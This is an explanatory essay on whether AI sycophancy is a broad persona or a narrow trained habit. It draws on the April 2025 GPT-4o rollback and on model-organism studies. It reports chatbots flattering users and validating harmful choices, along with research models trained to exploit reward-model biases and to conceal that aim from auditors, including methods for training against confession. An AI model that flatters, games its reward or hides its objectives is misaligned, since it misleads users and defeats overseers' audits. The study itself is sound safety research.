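# Is AI sycophancy a broad shift of persona or a narrow trained behaviour?

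## What would it mean for sycophancy to be part of a model's character?

In AI research, sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests. These chatbots run on large language models, which are text-generating programs that companies train further to act as assistants. Early work used the word loosely. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) applied it to any model that seeks human approval in unwanted ways. The problem became widely known in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company made the update to improve the model's "default personality".

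It is an open question whether "personality" is the right word. The update may have changed the character that ChatGPT plays, and the flattery, the agreement and the reckless encouragement all followed from that. Or training may have taught the model one particular response, or several unrelated ones that appeared together by chance. The difference matters most to the developers who have to fix the model, because correcting a character may fix everything at once, but they would have to find unrelated habits one by one.

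### What counts as sycophancy

In an invented example, a man shows an assistant his plan for a company that will post sourdough starter to subscribers. The plan leaves out the cost of postage. It also says that the largest firm in the trade sold two million boxes last year. The true number is 200,000, which the assistant gives when asked directly. The man adds that he is about to resign from his job. The assistant calls the plan brilliant and him a born entrepreneur, uses the false sales figure to estimate his revenue, and congratulates him on having the courage to resign.

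Using the two million is *sycophantic agreement*, which means endorsing a user's wrong claim or, in its other common form, dropping a correct answer when the user objects. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) define the first form in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, where c is the user's claim, y is the model's answer and y* is the truth. Sycophantic agreement is y = c where c ≠ y*, and genuine agreement is y = c where c = y*. They count only cases in which the model produces y* under a neutral prompt, since otherwise they would mistake ignorance for sycophancy.

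"Born entrepreneur" is *sycophantic praise*, exaggerated flattery of the user that can accompany a correct answer. If the assistant had corrected the sales figure but still called the man brilliant, Vennemeyer and colleagues would have labelled the response as sycophantic praise but not as sycophantic agreement.

The congratulations on resigning are harder to score, because there is no fact to check them against. They are an example of *social sycophancy*, the excessive validation of a user's feelings, actions or self-image. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu et al., 2025) bases its definition on the sociologist Erving Goffman's notion of "face", the self-image a person tries to keep up in company. A reply can protect the user's face by affirming him or by declining to impose on him, for example by hedging or accepting the premise of his question. On this account, the assistant could also have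 been sycophantic if it had only offered tips for the resignation letter, because it would have accepted his framing without addressing whether resigning was wise. Cheng and colleagues regard agreement with false claims as a special case of social sycophancy, so their definition covers the whole reply, but it describes only what such replies do to the user.

Warmth alone does not make a reply sycophantic. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes three necessary conditions: the user gives a cue, the reply shifts toward it, and the shift compromises epistemic integrity, for example factual grounding, scrutiny of premises or correction where the user needs it. By that rule the praise for the sourdough plan counts, because it replaced a needed warning about postage. The same praise for a sound plan would not count, and neither would a correction given in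 a kind tone. Vennemeyer and colleagues use a cruder measure that counts any exaggerated praise of the user, deserved or not. An assistant that is gushing but honest could therefore be sycophantic by their measure and acceptable under the three conditions.

*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers and sorts the behaviours in them by whether the reply favours the user's positions or the user as a person, and whether it does so openly or through framing, omission and tone. Forty-four of the papers dealt with open agreement with a checkable error, twelve with open praise of the user's abilities or character, and one with unspoken deference to the user as a person. So there is much more evidence about agreement than about manner, which is where a change of character ought to show. Like most recent researchers, Ye and colleagues treat sycophancy as a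 pattern in what models write and assume no motive behind it.

### How training produces an assistant

A developer first trains a model to predict the next piece of text across a large collection of books, web pages, code and conversation. This stage, called pre-training, produces a base model. Predicting what a person will write next requires some model of that person. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares the base model to an author who must keep track of the psychology of many characters, which it calls personas. A base model can continue a forum thread about the sourdough business in the voice of a cheerleader or a weary accountant.

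Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is any further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company uses ideal responses written by humans or existing models for this step.

The next stage trains the assistant on judgements of quality. In the classic method, described in *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), people rank several responses to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant to produce replies that the reward model scores higher. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips the reward model and adjusts the assistant directly on pairs of responses, one marked better than the other. The newest stage, according to the textbook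 *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), applies reinforcement learning to tasks whose answers a program can verify. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, the two pipelines studied in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), use supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in that order. Companies can also combine several signals. OpenAI, for example, weighs whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them.

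A model may also come to do whatever it believes a reward model scores highly, whether or not the user wants it. This is *reward-model sycophancy*, and it need not involve flattery. For example, if the assistant has learned that reward models favour numbered lists, it gives the sourdough man a numbered list even though he asked for plain paragraphs.

All of these methods act on replies. A high score for the reply to the sourdough man makes similar replies more likely, but it doesn't specify how the optimiser should change the model's parameters to produce them. The model might acquire a reflex specific to business plans, drift toward a flattering character, or learn praise, agreement and encouragement separately. An observer could not tell which had happened from the reply alone.

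### Three accounts of one reply

On the *narrow-behaviour view*, training taught the model a specific response to specific kinds of prompt. The model has learned something like "when a user presents a plan, praise it", and it responds to a poem or a request to check a sum as it did before that training. Marks and colleagues mention a general version of this view as one of the rivals to their own. In that version, assistants are shallow systems that "narrowly pattern-match user inputs to training data".

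The *persona view* holds that training changed the character the model plays, and that the separate behaviours follow from this change. A persona here is a set of traits that appear together across many contexts. Marks and colleagues predict that training on a prompt x and a reply y makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would say y in response to x. They expect this because the base model can already portray many characters, and adjusting one of them is probably an easier way to fit the training data than building new mechanisms from scratch.

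But several different characters would praise the sourdough plan. A flatterer would praise it, accept the sales figure and applaud the resignation. An honest enthusiast with poor business judgment would do the same, but would also make mistakes in conversations where nobody's feelings were at stake. A kind friend might praise the plan and still tell him to check the sales figure. The persona view therefore makes a firm prediction only once someone has specified the character.

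On the *separate-habits view*, several distinct habits grew together because the same training rewarded them all. When a user gives a whole reply one thumbs-up, that rating reinforces the compliment, the false figure and the applause for resigning. Removing one of these habits would leave the others in place. Vennemeyer and colleagues observe that researchers often assume an answer without arguing for it, with many treating agreement and praise as products of a single process and others studying each separately.

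It is easy to fit any of these stories to a result after the fact, and the persona view has drawn that complaint directly. In the LessWrong discussion of *the persona selection model*, a commenter objected that most of the evidence for it could have passed as support had it come out the other way, and asked for surprising predictions made in advance. One of the essay's authors disputed this case by case, and the commenter granted that at least one result would be hard to spin. The request is reasonable either way. For sycophancy, the predictions look like this:

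| | Narrow behaviour | Persona | Separate habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contexts that training did not cover | Little change, except on prompts that resemble the training ones | Change wherever the assistant speaks in character | Each habit spreads as far as it happens to; praise may reach poems while agreement on facts stays put |
| Traits that training did not reward, such as tone | No change | Tone and other traits shift to match the character | No change, unless a trait is tied to one of the rewarded habits |
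| Representation inside the model | A link from certain prompts to a certain response | A shared representation of a character or trait, active across the different behaviours | A distinct representation for each habit |
| Effect of one correction | Removes the trained response, and little else needs removing | Weakens all the behaviours together | Removes one habit and leaves the others |

### Why a broad change does not settle it

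Suppose that after an update, an assistant gives more praise, accepts more false figures and applauds more rash decisions in conversations about business, poetry and medicine. That counts against the narrow view if the update did not train on poetry or medicine. Otherwise the change might not be a shift of persona, since a large enough collection of narrow lessons would also look broad. Outsiders seldom know what a commercial model's update trained on.

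The finding does not help us choose between the persona view and the separate-habits view, since both predict it. Comparing many models does not help much either. If the models that flatter users most also agree with them most, a shared character behind both behaviours would explain the pattern, but so would reward signals that favour both.

Researchers can test whether sycophancy is a broad persona or a narrow behaviour by changing one trait and seeing whether others change too. Vennemeyer and colleagues reason that disturbing a mechanism shared by several behaviours should affect them all, while changing a behaviour that has its own mechanism should leave the rest alone. One way to change a trait is through training. A researcher might reward an ordinary assistant only for accepting false sales figures, then check whether it begins telling people that they are born entrepreneurs. The training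 replies would have to be free of compliments and gushing, or they would teach the traits she is testing for. She could also use a steering vector, a direction added to the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) to strengthen or weaken a behaviour.

Steering a model and training it on a single trait test slightly different things. If praise and agreement could be steered independently, that would show they are not one mechanism, but a single persona could still produce both. Suppressing praise downstream of that persona would leave agreement unchanged. Training a single trait tests the persona view more directly, because Marks and colleagues' prediction is about how training on a reply changes the model's character.

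Marks and colleagues also describe a possibility that fits none of the columns well. A model trained to keep users engaged might learn to pick whichever character holds each user's attention. The sourdough man would get a cheerleader, and someone who enjoys an argument would get a sparring partner. None of these characters need aim to engage anyone, but the system as a whole would behave as if it had that aim. A search for a single flattering persona could miss this, and so could a test that tried only one kind of user.

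The answer could also differ between traits. Training a model to praise users might change its tone as well, because both are parts of one character, but leave its agreement with users about facts unchanged. Researchers who trained praise and measured only tone would then conclude that sycophancy is a persona, while researchers who measured only agreement would conclude that it is a habit.

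## What changed in GPT-4o in April 2025?

By the spring of 2025, ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, focusing on personality and helpfulness. It withdrew one of them after less than a week. Almost everything the public knows about that version comes from two OpenAI blog posts, a later newspaper investigation and some screenshots.

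### From rollout to rollback

According to OpenAI, the rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Staff watched early usage over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. On Monday 28 April they began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

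OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt as a stopgap while it replaced the model. Willison (2025), a developer who blogs about language models, compared leaked copies of the prompt from before and after the change. The old prompt told the model to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe", while the new one told it to be direct and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". An OpenAI employee had publicly blamed the original system message, but Willison later added that OpenAI had ruled out the "vibe" line as the cause, and that other observers had seen it in the prompt long before April.

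The replacement was also sycophantic. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Staff called the withdrawn version HH and the restored one, from late March, GG. On the Sunday of the episode, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the personality too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. Comparing ChatGPT during the episode with ChatGPT just before or after it therefore means comparing a more sycophantic model with a less sycophantic one, not with a neutral baseline.

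### OpenAI's account of the cause

OpenAI builds an update by testing many small adjustments separately and then combining them. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

One of the changes added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback, which sometimes favours agreeable replies, probably amplified the shift.

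Some invented numbers show how that could happen. Suppose an honest reply to the sourdough man scores 8 on the primary signal and 4 on users' thumbs ratings, while a flattering reply scores 5 and 9. If the thumbs ratings count for 30% of the total, the honest reply wins by 6.8 to 6.2. At 40%, the flattering reply wins by 6.6 to 6.4, and training starts to push the model toward flattery. Two changes that each shifted the balance a little could pass their separate tests and fail in combination. OpenAI has not published how much weight it gave each signal.

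Two other accounts are simpler. In its first post, OpenAI wrote only that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams who analysed HH found one cause, too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. All three accounts involve user feedback, but they differ on how much else contributed.

It is also unclear how new the thumbs signal was. Willison was surprised that OpenAI, which had collected this data for years, had apparently not used it this way before. If the signal was new in April, it cannot explain why people were already complaining about flattery in March. But OpenAI said in its first post that it regularly uses thumbs feedback to shape its models, so the April update may only have used familiar data in a new way.

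Memory is a less likely cause. OpenAI had seen stored memories make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Mikhail Parakhin, whom Goedecke describes as an AI insider in *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"*, gives a different account of memory's role. He recalled that when his team first let users see the profiles a model had written of them, lines such as "has narcissistic tendencies" offended people so much that the team had to hide the profiles. By his account, that reaction led to the "extreme sycophancy" training, in which developers deliberately trained the models to spare users' feelings. OpenAI has described its own case as an accident, and its published guidelines already included an instruction not to flatter.

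### Why the tests missed it

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. The engineers then ran A/B tests, which compare results from users given different versions. HH won these tests. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees.

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts before release, also generally looked good. They covered areas including maths, coding, chat performance and personality, but none of the evaluations used to decide on a launch tracked sycophancy. The remaining check was a hands-on trial by experienced staff, some of whom thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the test users had liked it.

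What those staff noticed matters because the persona view predicts a change of manner, among other things. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, though some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The newspaper's sources remember a more specific warning. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH felt off, was too eager to keep conversations going, and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. In both accounts, people who knew the model well noticed its manner first.

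Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality*, quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper's guess about the A/B tests. She suggested that more flattering answers probably win when people compare two replies side by side, but that people come to hate flattery when it is everywhere. That fits OpenAI's admission that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. If she is right, comparing single replies could not measure the breadth of the flattery, which is what matters for the persona view.

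### How broad was the change?

The best evidence comes from OpenAI, which had usage data that nobody else had and little reason to exaggerate the fault. In its first post, OpenAI called the update "overly flattering or agreeable". In its second, it listed flattery, validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. Flattery is sycophantic praise, and the other four mostly fit the definition of social sycophancy.

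The list is a little odd as a description of one character. A cheerleader would try to talk a user out of his doubts and low mood, while a model that strengthens them is behaving more like a yes-man, who goes along with whatever the user already feels. If the update did give the model a persona, it was probably closer to the yes-man, although most people noticed the cheerleading.

OpenAI did not say how often any of these behaviours occurred, and it published no conversations. It also did not mention agreement with factual errors, the best-studied kind of sycophancy. "Agreeable" might include that or might only mean enthusiasm for users' ideas.

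Transcripts are the next best evidence. The most useful one is GPT-4o's reply to a Reddit user's business plan for selling "shit on a stick". Willison quoted it on 30 April with a link to the prompt, so readers can check what the model was answering. GPT-4o called the idea genius and praised the user's thinking on production, safety and marketing. According to the Reddit post's title, it also recommended investing $30,000 in the business. The reply has the same mixture of praise and encouragement as the one to the sourdough man, though the plan is much worse.

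Most of the other cases are single screenshots. Nolan describes one in which a user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", and the model called this "incredibly powerful". Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) relays two more from other outlets. ChatGPT appeared to tell one user it was proud of them for coming off medication, and to reassure another who had saved a toaster instead of three cows and two cats. Such screenshots may not show the user's custom instructions, stored memories or earlier messages, any of which could have changed the reply.

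*The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a Bloomberg test that has a different weakness. A tester posing as someone with an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and it wrote them. That is dangerous, but a model that simply follows instructions would also have written them.

The many user complaints are even weaker evidence. People post the replies that amuse or alarm them, so their posts cannot show how common the behaviour was. Goldman (2025) describes, in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, asking for feedback on an outline and getting increasingly lavish praise, including "a game-changer". The writer Tim Urban joked that the model's feedback on his manuscript made him feel like Mark Twain. Goedecke came closer to a repeatable test by observing that GPT-4o always answered 130 or 135 when a user asked it to guess their IQ, but he gave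 no figure for an earlier version.

No one appears to have published measurements of several traits before and after the update, and outsiders would have found it hard to make them. Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported at launch that the update was available only in ChatGPT, not through the API, which lets researchers send a model thousands of prompts automatically. The March version was available through the API, so researchers could have tested only that version at scale. OpenAI released no new benchmark scores with the update.

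### Emoji and gushing came earlier

People who remember the episode as a change of personality often have a whole manner in mind, with emoji, exclamations and breathless praise. Those traits did not all arrive in April. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* give the announced changes in order:

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI announced about GPT-4o's style | What became of that version |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January | "A bit more enthusiastic" use of emoji, perhaps especially with users who use them | Later updates replaced it |
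| 27 March | Fewer emoji and less nested formatting; slightly more concise and clear | Default again after the rollback |
| 25 April | "Subtle changes" to make it more proactive and better at guiding conversations; nothing about emoji | Withdrawn from 28 April |

Complaints about gushing began with the January update. In the OpenAI forum thread *Was anyone else's experience with GPT4o completely ruined after recent Update?* (2025), one user wrote that a studious brainstorming assistant had turned into an "effusively gushing, emoji-abusing teenager". The user counted 43 emoji in one reply and 56 when the model tried again. Others described short, broken sentences and heavy use of bold and italics in fiction, emails and advertising copy. One asked for a scene in medieval English and got the same broken sentences.

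The March update pleased some of these people. In another forum thread, *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2025), a user was thankful for it and called the January version worse than the original GPT-3.5. But complaints about flattery continued. On 22 April, two days before the rollout of HH began, Crouse (2025), in *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem*, blamed the March update for a model that users found relentlessly cheerful and unwilling to challenge even their worst ideas. Staff had told The Verge in February that they wanted to get rid of "empty praise". When the April update came out, Altman conceded that the model "glazes" (flatters) too much, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

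OpenAI announced the increase in emoji in January and a cut in March. The gushing tone was also present by January, and flattery was a common complaint about the March version. The withdrawn update sharply increased flattery and validation, and added the eagerness to keep conversations going that the Model Behavior team disliked. That eagerness may be what OpenAI advertised as being "more proactive". The update may also have changed emoji use, since Neowin reports that OpenAI promised better formatting without giving details. But OpenAI did not mention emoji in its April release note or in either post about sycophancy.

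### What this means for the three views

GPT-4o's behaviour counts against the strictest narrow-behaviour view, since a model that had learned only to praise business plans would not have congratulated someone on stopping medication or encouraged a man who thought he was God. But the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings came from ChatGPT users, who presumably rated conversations on many subjects, so training may have rewarded agreeable replies in all of these settings.

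The testers' unease about tone gives the persona view some support. That support is weaker because users may well click thumbs-up for warm, emphatic replies, which would make the tone another habit that training reinforced. OpenAI's use of the word "personality" adds little, because the company uses it to describe how ChatGPT seems to users and doesn't propose a mechanism inside the model in either post.

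The best argument for the separate-habits view is the timing. OpenAI announced fewer emoji in March, and within a month users were complaining loudly about flattery. If both habits came from one gushing character, they should have risen and fallen together. This evidence is only suggestive, because the announcement relied on early testers' impressions, OpenAI may have trained emoji down deliberately, and a character can flatter people without emoji. Still, it is a reason not to count emoji as part of a single April shift.

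The Sunday-night patch is weak evidence about whether one correction weakens all the behaviours together. OpenAI made the change to reduce "much of the negative impact" but did not say which behaviours it reduced. The new prompt asked for honesty, directness and professionalism as well as less flattery, so it could have weakened several separate habits at once. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, warned Goldman that telling a model not to be sycophantic might only teach it not to be obvious about it. The rollback is even weaker evidence, because replacing the whole model would have removed the sycophancy whether it came from a persona or a set of habits.

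To tell whether the update caused a broad shift of persona or a narrow trained behaviour, someone would have to run the same prompts through GG and HH and score praise, factual agreement, encouragement and tone separately. They would also need to know which of those traits the new reward had favoured. OpenAI is the only organisation known to have both models and the training records, and it has published no such comparison.

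## How do models built to be sycophantic behave?

Only OpenAI can rerun the April update, but other researchers can train their own sycophantic models and know exactly what went into the training. A model deliberately trained to have a flaw, so that researchers can study it, is usually called a *model organism*.

The best-known sycophantic model organism is a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that does whatever it has learned that reward models score highly, rather than setting out to flatter its users. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described it in March 2025 in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They call a model X-sycophantic if it acts in the ways it expects X to prefer, where X can be the user, a particular person or a reward model. They chose reward models as the target because they wanted a realistic hidden aim that they knew about and teams of auditors would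 have to discover.

### Teaching a model what reward models like

The training began with 522,670 fictional documents that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote, set in a world where Oxford researchers had published a study of the mistakes, or biases, of reward models. They included paper abstracts, company memos, chat logs and a food blog about the unexplained chocolate in AI-generated recipes. Together they described 52 biases, with an emphasis on users' dislike of the results.

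According to these documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even where chocolate doesn't belong. They also reward camelCase names for Python variables, against the Python convention, and whole numbers written with a decimal point ("August has 31.0 days"). Responses supposedly score higher if they put a country's population in brackets after its name, or recommend more films after mentioning one. Some of the supposed preferences are obnoxious or harmful, such as those for asking the user for a tip in German replies and for giving health advice that never suggests seeing a doctor.

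Haiku learned the contents of the training documents well but did not yet act on them. On a multiple-choice quiz about the fictional study, it gave the right answers an average probability of 90%, up from 42% before training.

Marks and colleagues next trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases, holding out the other five as a test. To make examples, they told the model to maximise its reward-model score and to plan each reply in a hidden scratchpad. They then deleted the instruction and the planning, leaving 74,177 ordinary-looking exchanges. Just over half of these exploited at least one bias. They also filtered out any exchange where a held-out bias could have applied. For example, one held-out bias was a preference for colour words in Spanish replies, so they dropped all Spanish replies.

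The last stage was reinforcement learning. The model earned points for each trained bias it exploited and lost many more if it mentioned reward-model biases at all. Marks and colleagues had to simulate this reward because real reward models give low scores to replies that exploit these biases. A quarter of the prompts were attempts to trick the model into revealing its aim, so it got a good deal of practice at concealing it. This secrecy was itself one of the 47 trained biases, since the documents had claimed that reward models give low scores to replies that admit flaws in training.

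### What happened to the biases it never practised

Marks and colleagues measured how often the model exploited a bias, counting only replies in which it could have. For the chocolate bias, this is the share of recipes that contain chocolate. Ordinary Haiku's rate is above zero because some recipes contain chocolate even without the bias.

| Stage | 47 trained biases | 5 held-out biases |
|---|---|---|
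| Ordinary Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After fine-tuning | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

Surprisingly, the right-hand column shows that as the model was trained on the other biases, it also showed more of the biases nobody had demonstrated to it, such as ending a poem with a rhyme about writing the poem or closing a legal discussion by urging the user to call 911. The tendency was strong, but the model still passed up more than half of its opportunities.

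A second test used biases that were not in the documents. The model read several news articles, one of which reported a newly discovered bias in reward models, such as a preference for code blocks, the word "riveting" or references to Harry Potter. It then answered a question about a different article. In one case, it put a solar panel's efficiency figures in a needless code block.

A model that had simply become suggestible might do the same, so Marks and colleagues also ran versions where the article attributed the new preference to mathematicians, physicists, academic reviewers or language learners. They subtracted the average rate for those groups from the rate for reward models. The difference was close to zero for ordinary Haiku and the model that had only read the documents, and it rose over the later training.

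The narrow-behaviour view cannot easily explain this, because learning 47 separate responses would not lead a model to pick up another from a news article. But the breadth depended on the documents. When Marks and colleagues left them out and kept the rest of the training, the rate for held-out biases rose only from 17% to 20%, which is within the margin of error. Training on dozens of quirks did not produce new ones unless the model had also learned what the quirks had in common.

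That comparison is imperfect. The model that skipped the documents also learned the trained biases less well, which may explain part of the difference. It also showed some increase on the news-article test, which Marks and colleagues could not explain. Finally, the filter missed a few examples of the held-out biases in the fine-tuning data. To address this, they ran a version without fine-tuning, and the held-out biases still rose.

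These biases were a poor test of the persona view, which predicts that a trained behaviour will spread when it points to a recognisable character. No familiar type of person puts chocolate in everything and dislikes semicolons in JavaScript, so a base model has no ready-made character that fits these quirks. Its training data does include many flatterers, so the results don't show that flattery, too, spreads only when a model has been trained on text describing it.

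### One aim without one manner

If the man with the sourdough plan consulted this model, it might write last year's sales as 200,000.0 boxes, tell him that networking matters more than anything else in a career, and suggest that he open another savings account. The documents wouldn't make it especially likely to accept his figure of two million, and they would lead it to compliment him only if the conversation were in Chinese.

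At most five of the 52 biases would fit a sycophantic persona. These are the compliments in Chinese, saying it enjoyed any long text it summarises, reassuring people that maths can be difficult, asking about their favourite sports teams and using lots of exclamation marks in Portuguese. Fifteen of the others concern programming style. The model's manner is also inconsistent, since it should avoid asking questions in French, avoid the polite register in Japanese and never call an animal cute.

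The model's one learned aim, to score well with a reward model, produces dozens of behaviours in cooking, coding and travel advice. Under the persona view, a character would produce similar breadth, but these behaviours need not please the user or sound like the same person.

This made the aim very hard to see from outside. Marks and colleagues gave the model to four teams of auditors without telling them what was wrong with it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all of them found the aim. The fourth could only send the model messages. After more than 70 researcher-hours, it had listed fewer than 15% of the quirks and had not found their cause. When it asked the model to rate its own sycophancy, the average answer was 8.5 out of 10, but the team could not rule out that someone had trained each quirk in directly. Outsiders studying GPT-4o are in much the same position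 as the fourth team.

Marks and colleagues examined the model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many features that people can try to interpret. They looked at the marker that opens the assistant's turn in a sample of 100 ordinary chats. Two features connected with reward-model biases were active there, one in 96 of the chats and the other in 91. They suggest that the model uses this marker to store information about the character it is about to play. If so, the biases had become part of the assistant character and were not limited to specific tasks such as writing recipes. They admit that they thought of this explanation only after noticing one of the features.

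The secrecy also seemed specific to the assistant character. Before reinforcement learning, about 40% of the model's replies to prompts designed to expose it mentioned reward-model biases, and afterwards 3% did. That training used only the assistant's own voice. When Marks and colleagues had the model continue a plain passage describing "the assistant" in the third person, 11.4% of its continuations revealed important information about the biases.

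### The open replication

Outsiders could not examine Haiku's weights, so Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and released it with its training data. They used the same documents but replaced the two later stages with direct preference optimisation. For each prompt they sampled several replies, counted the biases in each, and paired the two replies showing the most biases with the two showing the fewest. They trained on 46 biases and again held out five. That makes 51 rather than 52, apparently because they taught secrecy in a separate step.

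Exploitation of the held-out biases rose again, so the result does not depend on Claude or on one training method. But when Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned the model only on high-scoring replies, with no low-scoring ones for contrast, it did not generalise to the held-out biases. One possible reason is that a high-scoring reply has many features the model could imitate, and comparing it with a low-scoring one helps the model learn which of them matter.

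The replica was also better at keeping its secret. After the secrecy training it almost never confessed, even when the questioner already knew the biases, and the third-person trick no longer worked. In one exchange, the model had explained photosynthesis, given an efficiency as both a percentage and odds, and recommended some documentaries. A user asked why it wrote odds that way. Before the secrecy training, the model blamed biases in reward models. Afterwards it said it just found this a helpful way to express probabilities.

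Sheshadri and colleagues also found a single feature that was active when the model quoted a population, added a stray decimal, recommended a film or told someone to vote. The same feature responded to the documents about the fictional study. This is consistent with one mechanism causing many quirks, but it is limited evidence because the feature already responded to chemistry and other technical text in the original Llama, and a feature can be active during a behaviour without causing it.

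### AuditBench's flatterers

The reward-model sycophant is an odd stand-in for GPT-4o because it pleases reward models rather than users. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built some closer matches for *AuditBench*, a set of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours. The researchers made four versions for each behaviour by combining two ways of implanting it with two ways of training the model not to confess.

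Five of the 14 behaviours bear on sycophancy:

| Behaviour | What the model does | When |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Flatters the user "in a sensible and appropriate way" | Always |
| Deference | Agrees with mild errors and affirms egregious ones | When the user is wrong |
| Emotional bond | Steers conversations so that the user becomes attached to it | Throughout a conversation |
| Contextual optimism | Gives only positive feedback | When the user is an Anthropic researcher |
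| Increasing pep | Becomes drastically more peppy | As a conversation goes on |

The researchers implanted a behaviour either by example or by description. To implant it by example, they fine-tuned the model on 3,000 conversations designed around the behaviour and 3,000 general ones meant to keep the model normal on most inputs. To implant it by description, a method borrowed from the reward-model sycophant, they trained the model on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour. The model then behaves the same way when a prompt tells it that it is PRISM-4.

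To discourage confessions, the researchers collected conversations in which a model had confessed, then rewrote its replies to remove the confession. They trained half of the final models on these rewritten replies and more examples of the behaviour. They trained the other half with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which also uses the original confessions as examples of what not to write.

All 56 models showed their planted behaviour more than ordinary Llama did, even after being trained not to confess to it. The test ran each model through 50 scenarios designed to bring the behaviour out and counted how often a classifier scored the behaviour at least 5 out of 10. The flattery and emotional-bond models are the most blatant. Sheshadri and colleagues report in the paper's accompanying blog post that these models show their behaviour in nearly every response.

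Deference is easier to miss, because it only appears when a user gets something wrong. An automated investigator that could chat freely with the four deference models identified the behaviour in 17 of 64 attempts. It succeeded in 41 when it could also read summaries of the models' conversations with Petri, a separate auditing program, even though Petri's scenarios mostly concerned opportunities for sabotage. These numbers measure how visible the deference is, which may differ from how strong it is. They suggest that someone chatting casually with a new assistant will notice flattery long before agreement with errors, which may partly explain why public complaints about GPT-4o were mostly about flattery.

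Models can evidently describe their own behaviour more easily when they learned it from descriptions than from examples. Across all 14 behaviours, models that had learned from examples confessed on about 9% of test prompts before any training against confessing, compared with about 51% for models that had learned from descriptions. KTO reduced these rates to about 1% and 2%, respectively. Averaged across its tools, the investigator identified 51.3% of the behaviours in description-trained models with the milder secrecy training, but only 22.2% in example-trained models with KTO.

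The contextual optimism model closely fits the narrow-behaviour view. It gushes at people who say they work at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally, so it is at least possible to build narrow sycophancy. The increasing pep model shows that a model can also be enthusiastic without being sycophantic. Summaries of its conversations described its rising enthusiasm directly, but investigators mistook this for sycophancy. Human users could make the same mistake, which is a reason to be cautious about complaints based on an assistant's tone.

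These results don't show that sycophancy is naturally narrow, because Sheshadri and colleagues deliberately trained each model to have only one behaviour. The general conversations discourage a behaviour from spreading, and the example set included borderline cases where it should not appear. They acknowledge that the models are narrow fine-tunes and may differ from models whose flaws arise more diffusely.

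They did run an automated scan of 11,060 transcripts for unplanned behaviours, and found only one that they could reproduce. Some models wrote the user's next message themselves, which they traced to a mistake in the KTO data and fixed by retraining the models. If the flattery models had also become extremely deferential, the scan might have caught it. But it did not score particular traits, and a classifier could easily have counted some extra agreeableness as part of the flattery. Other researchers have tested directly whether a trained behaviour spreads in this way, by fine-tuning models on answers that match a user's opinions.

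### Are real reward models anything like this?

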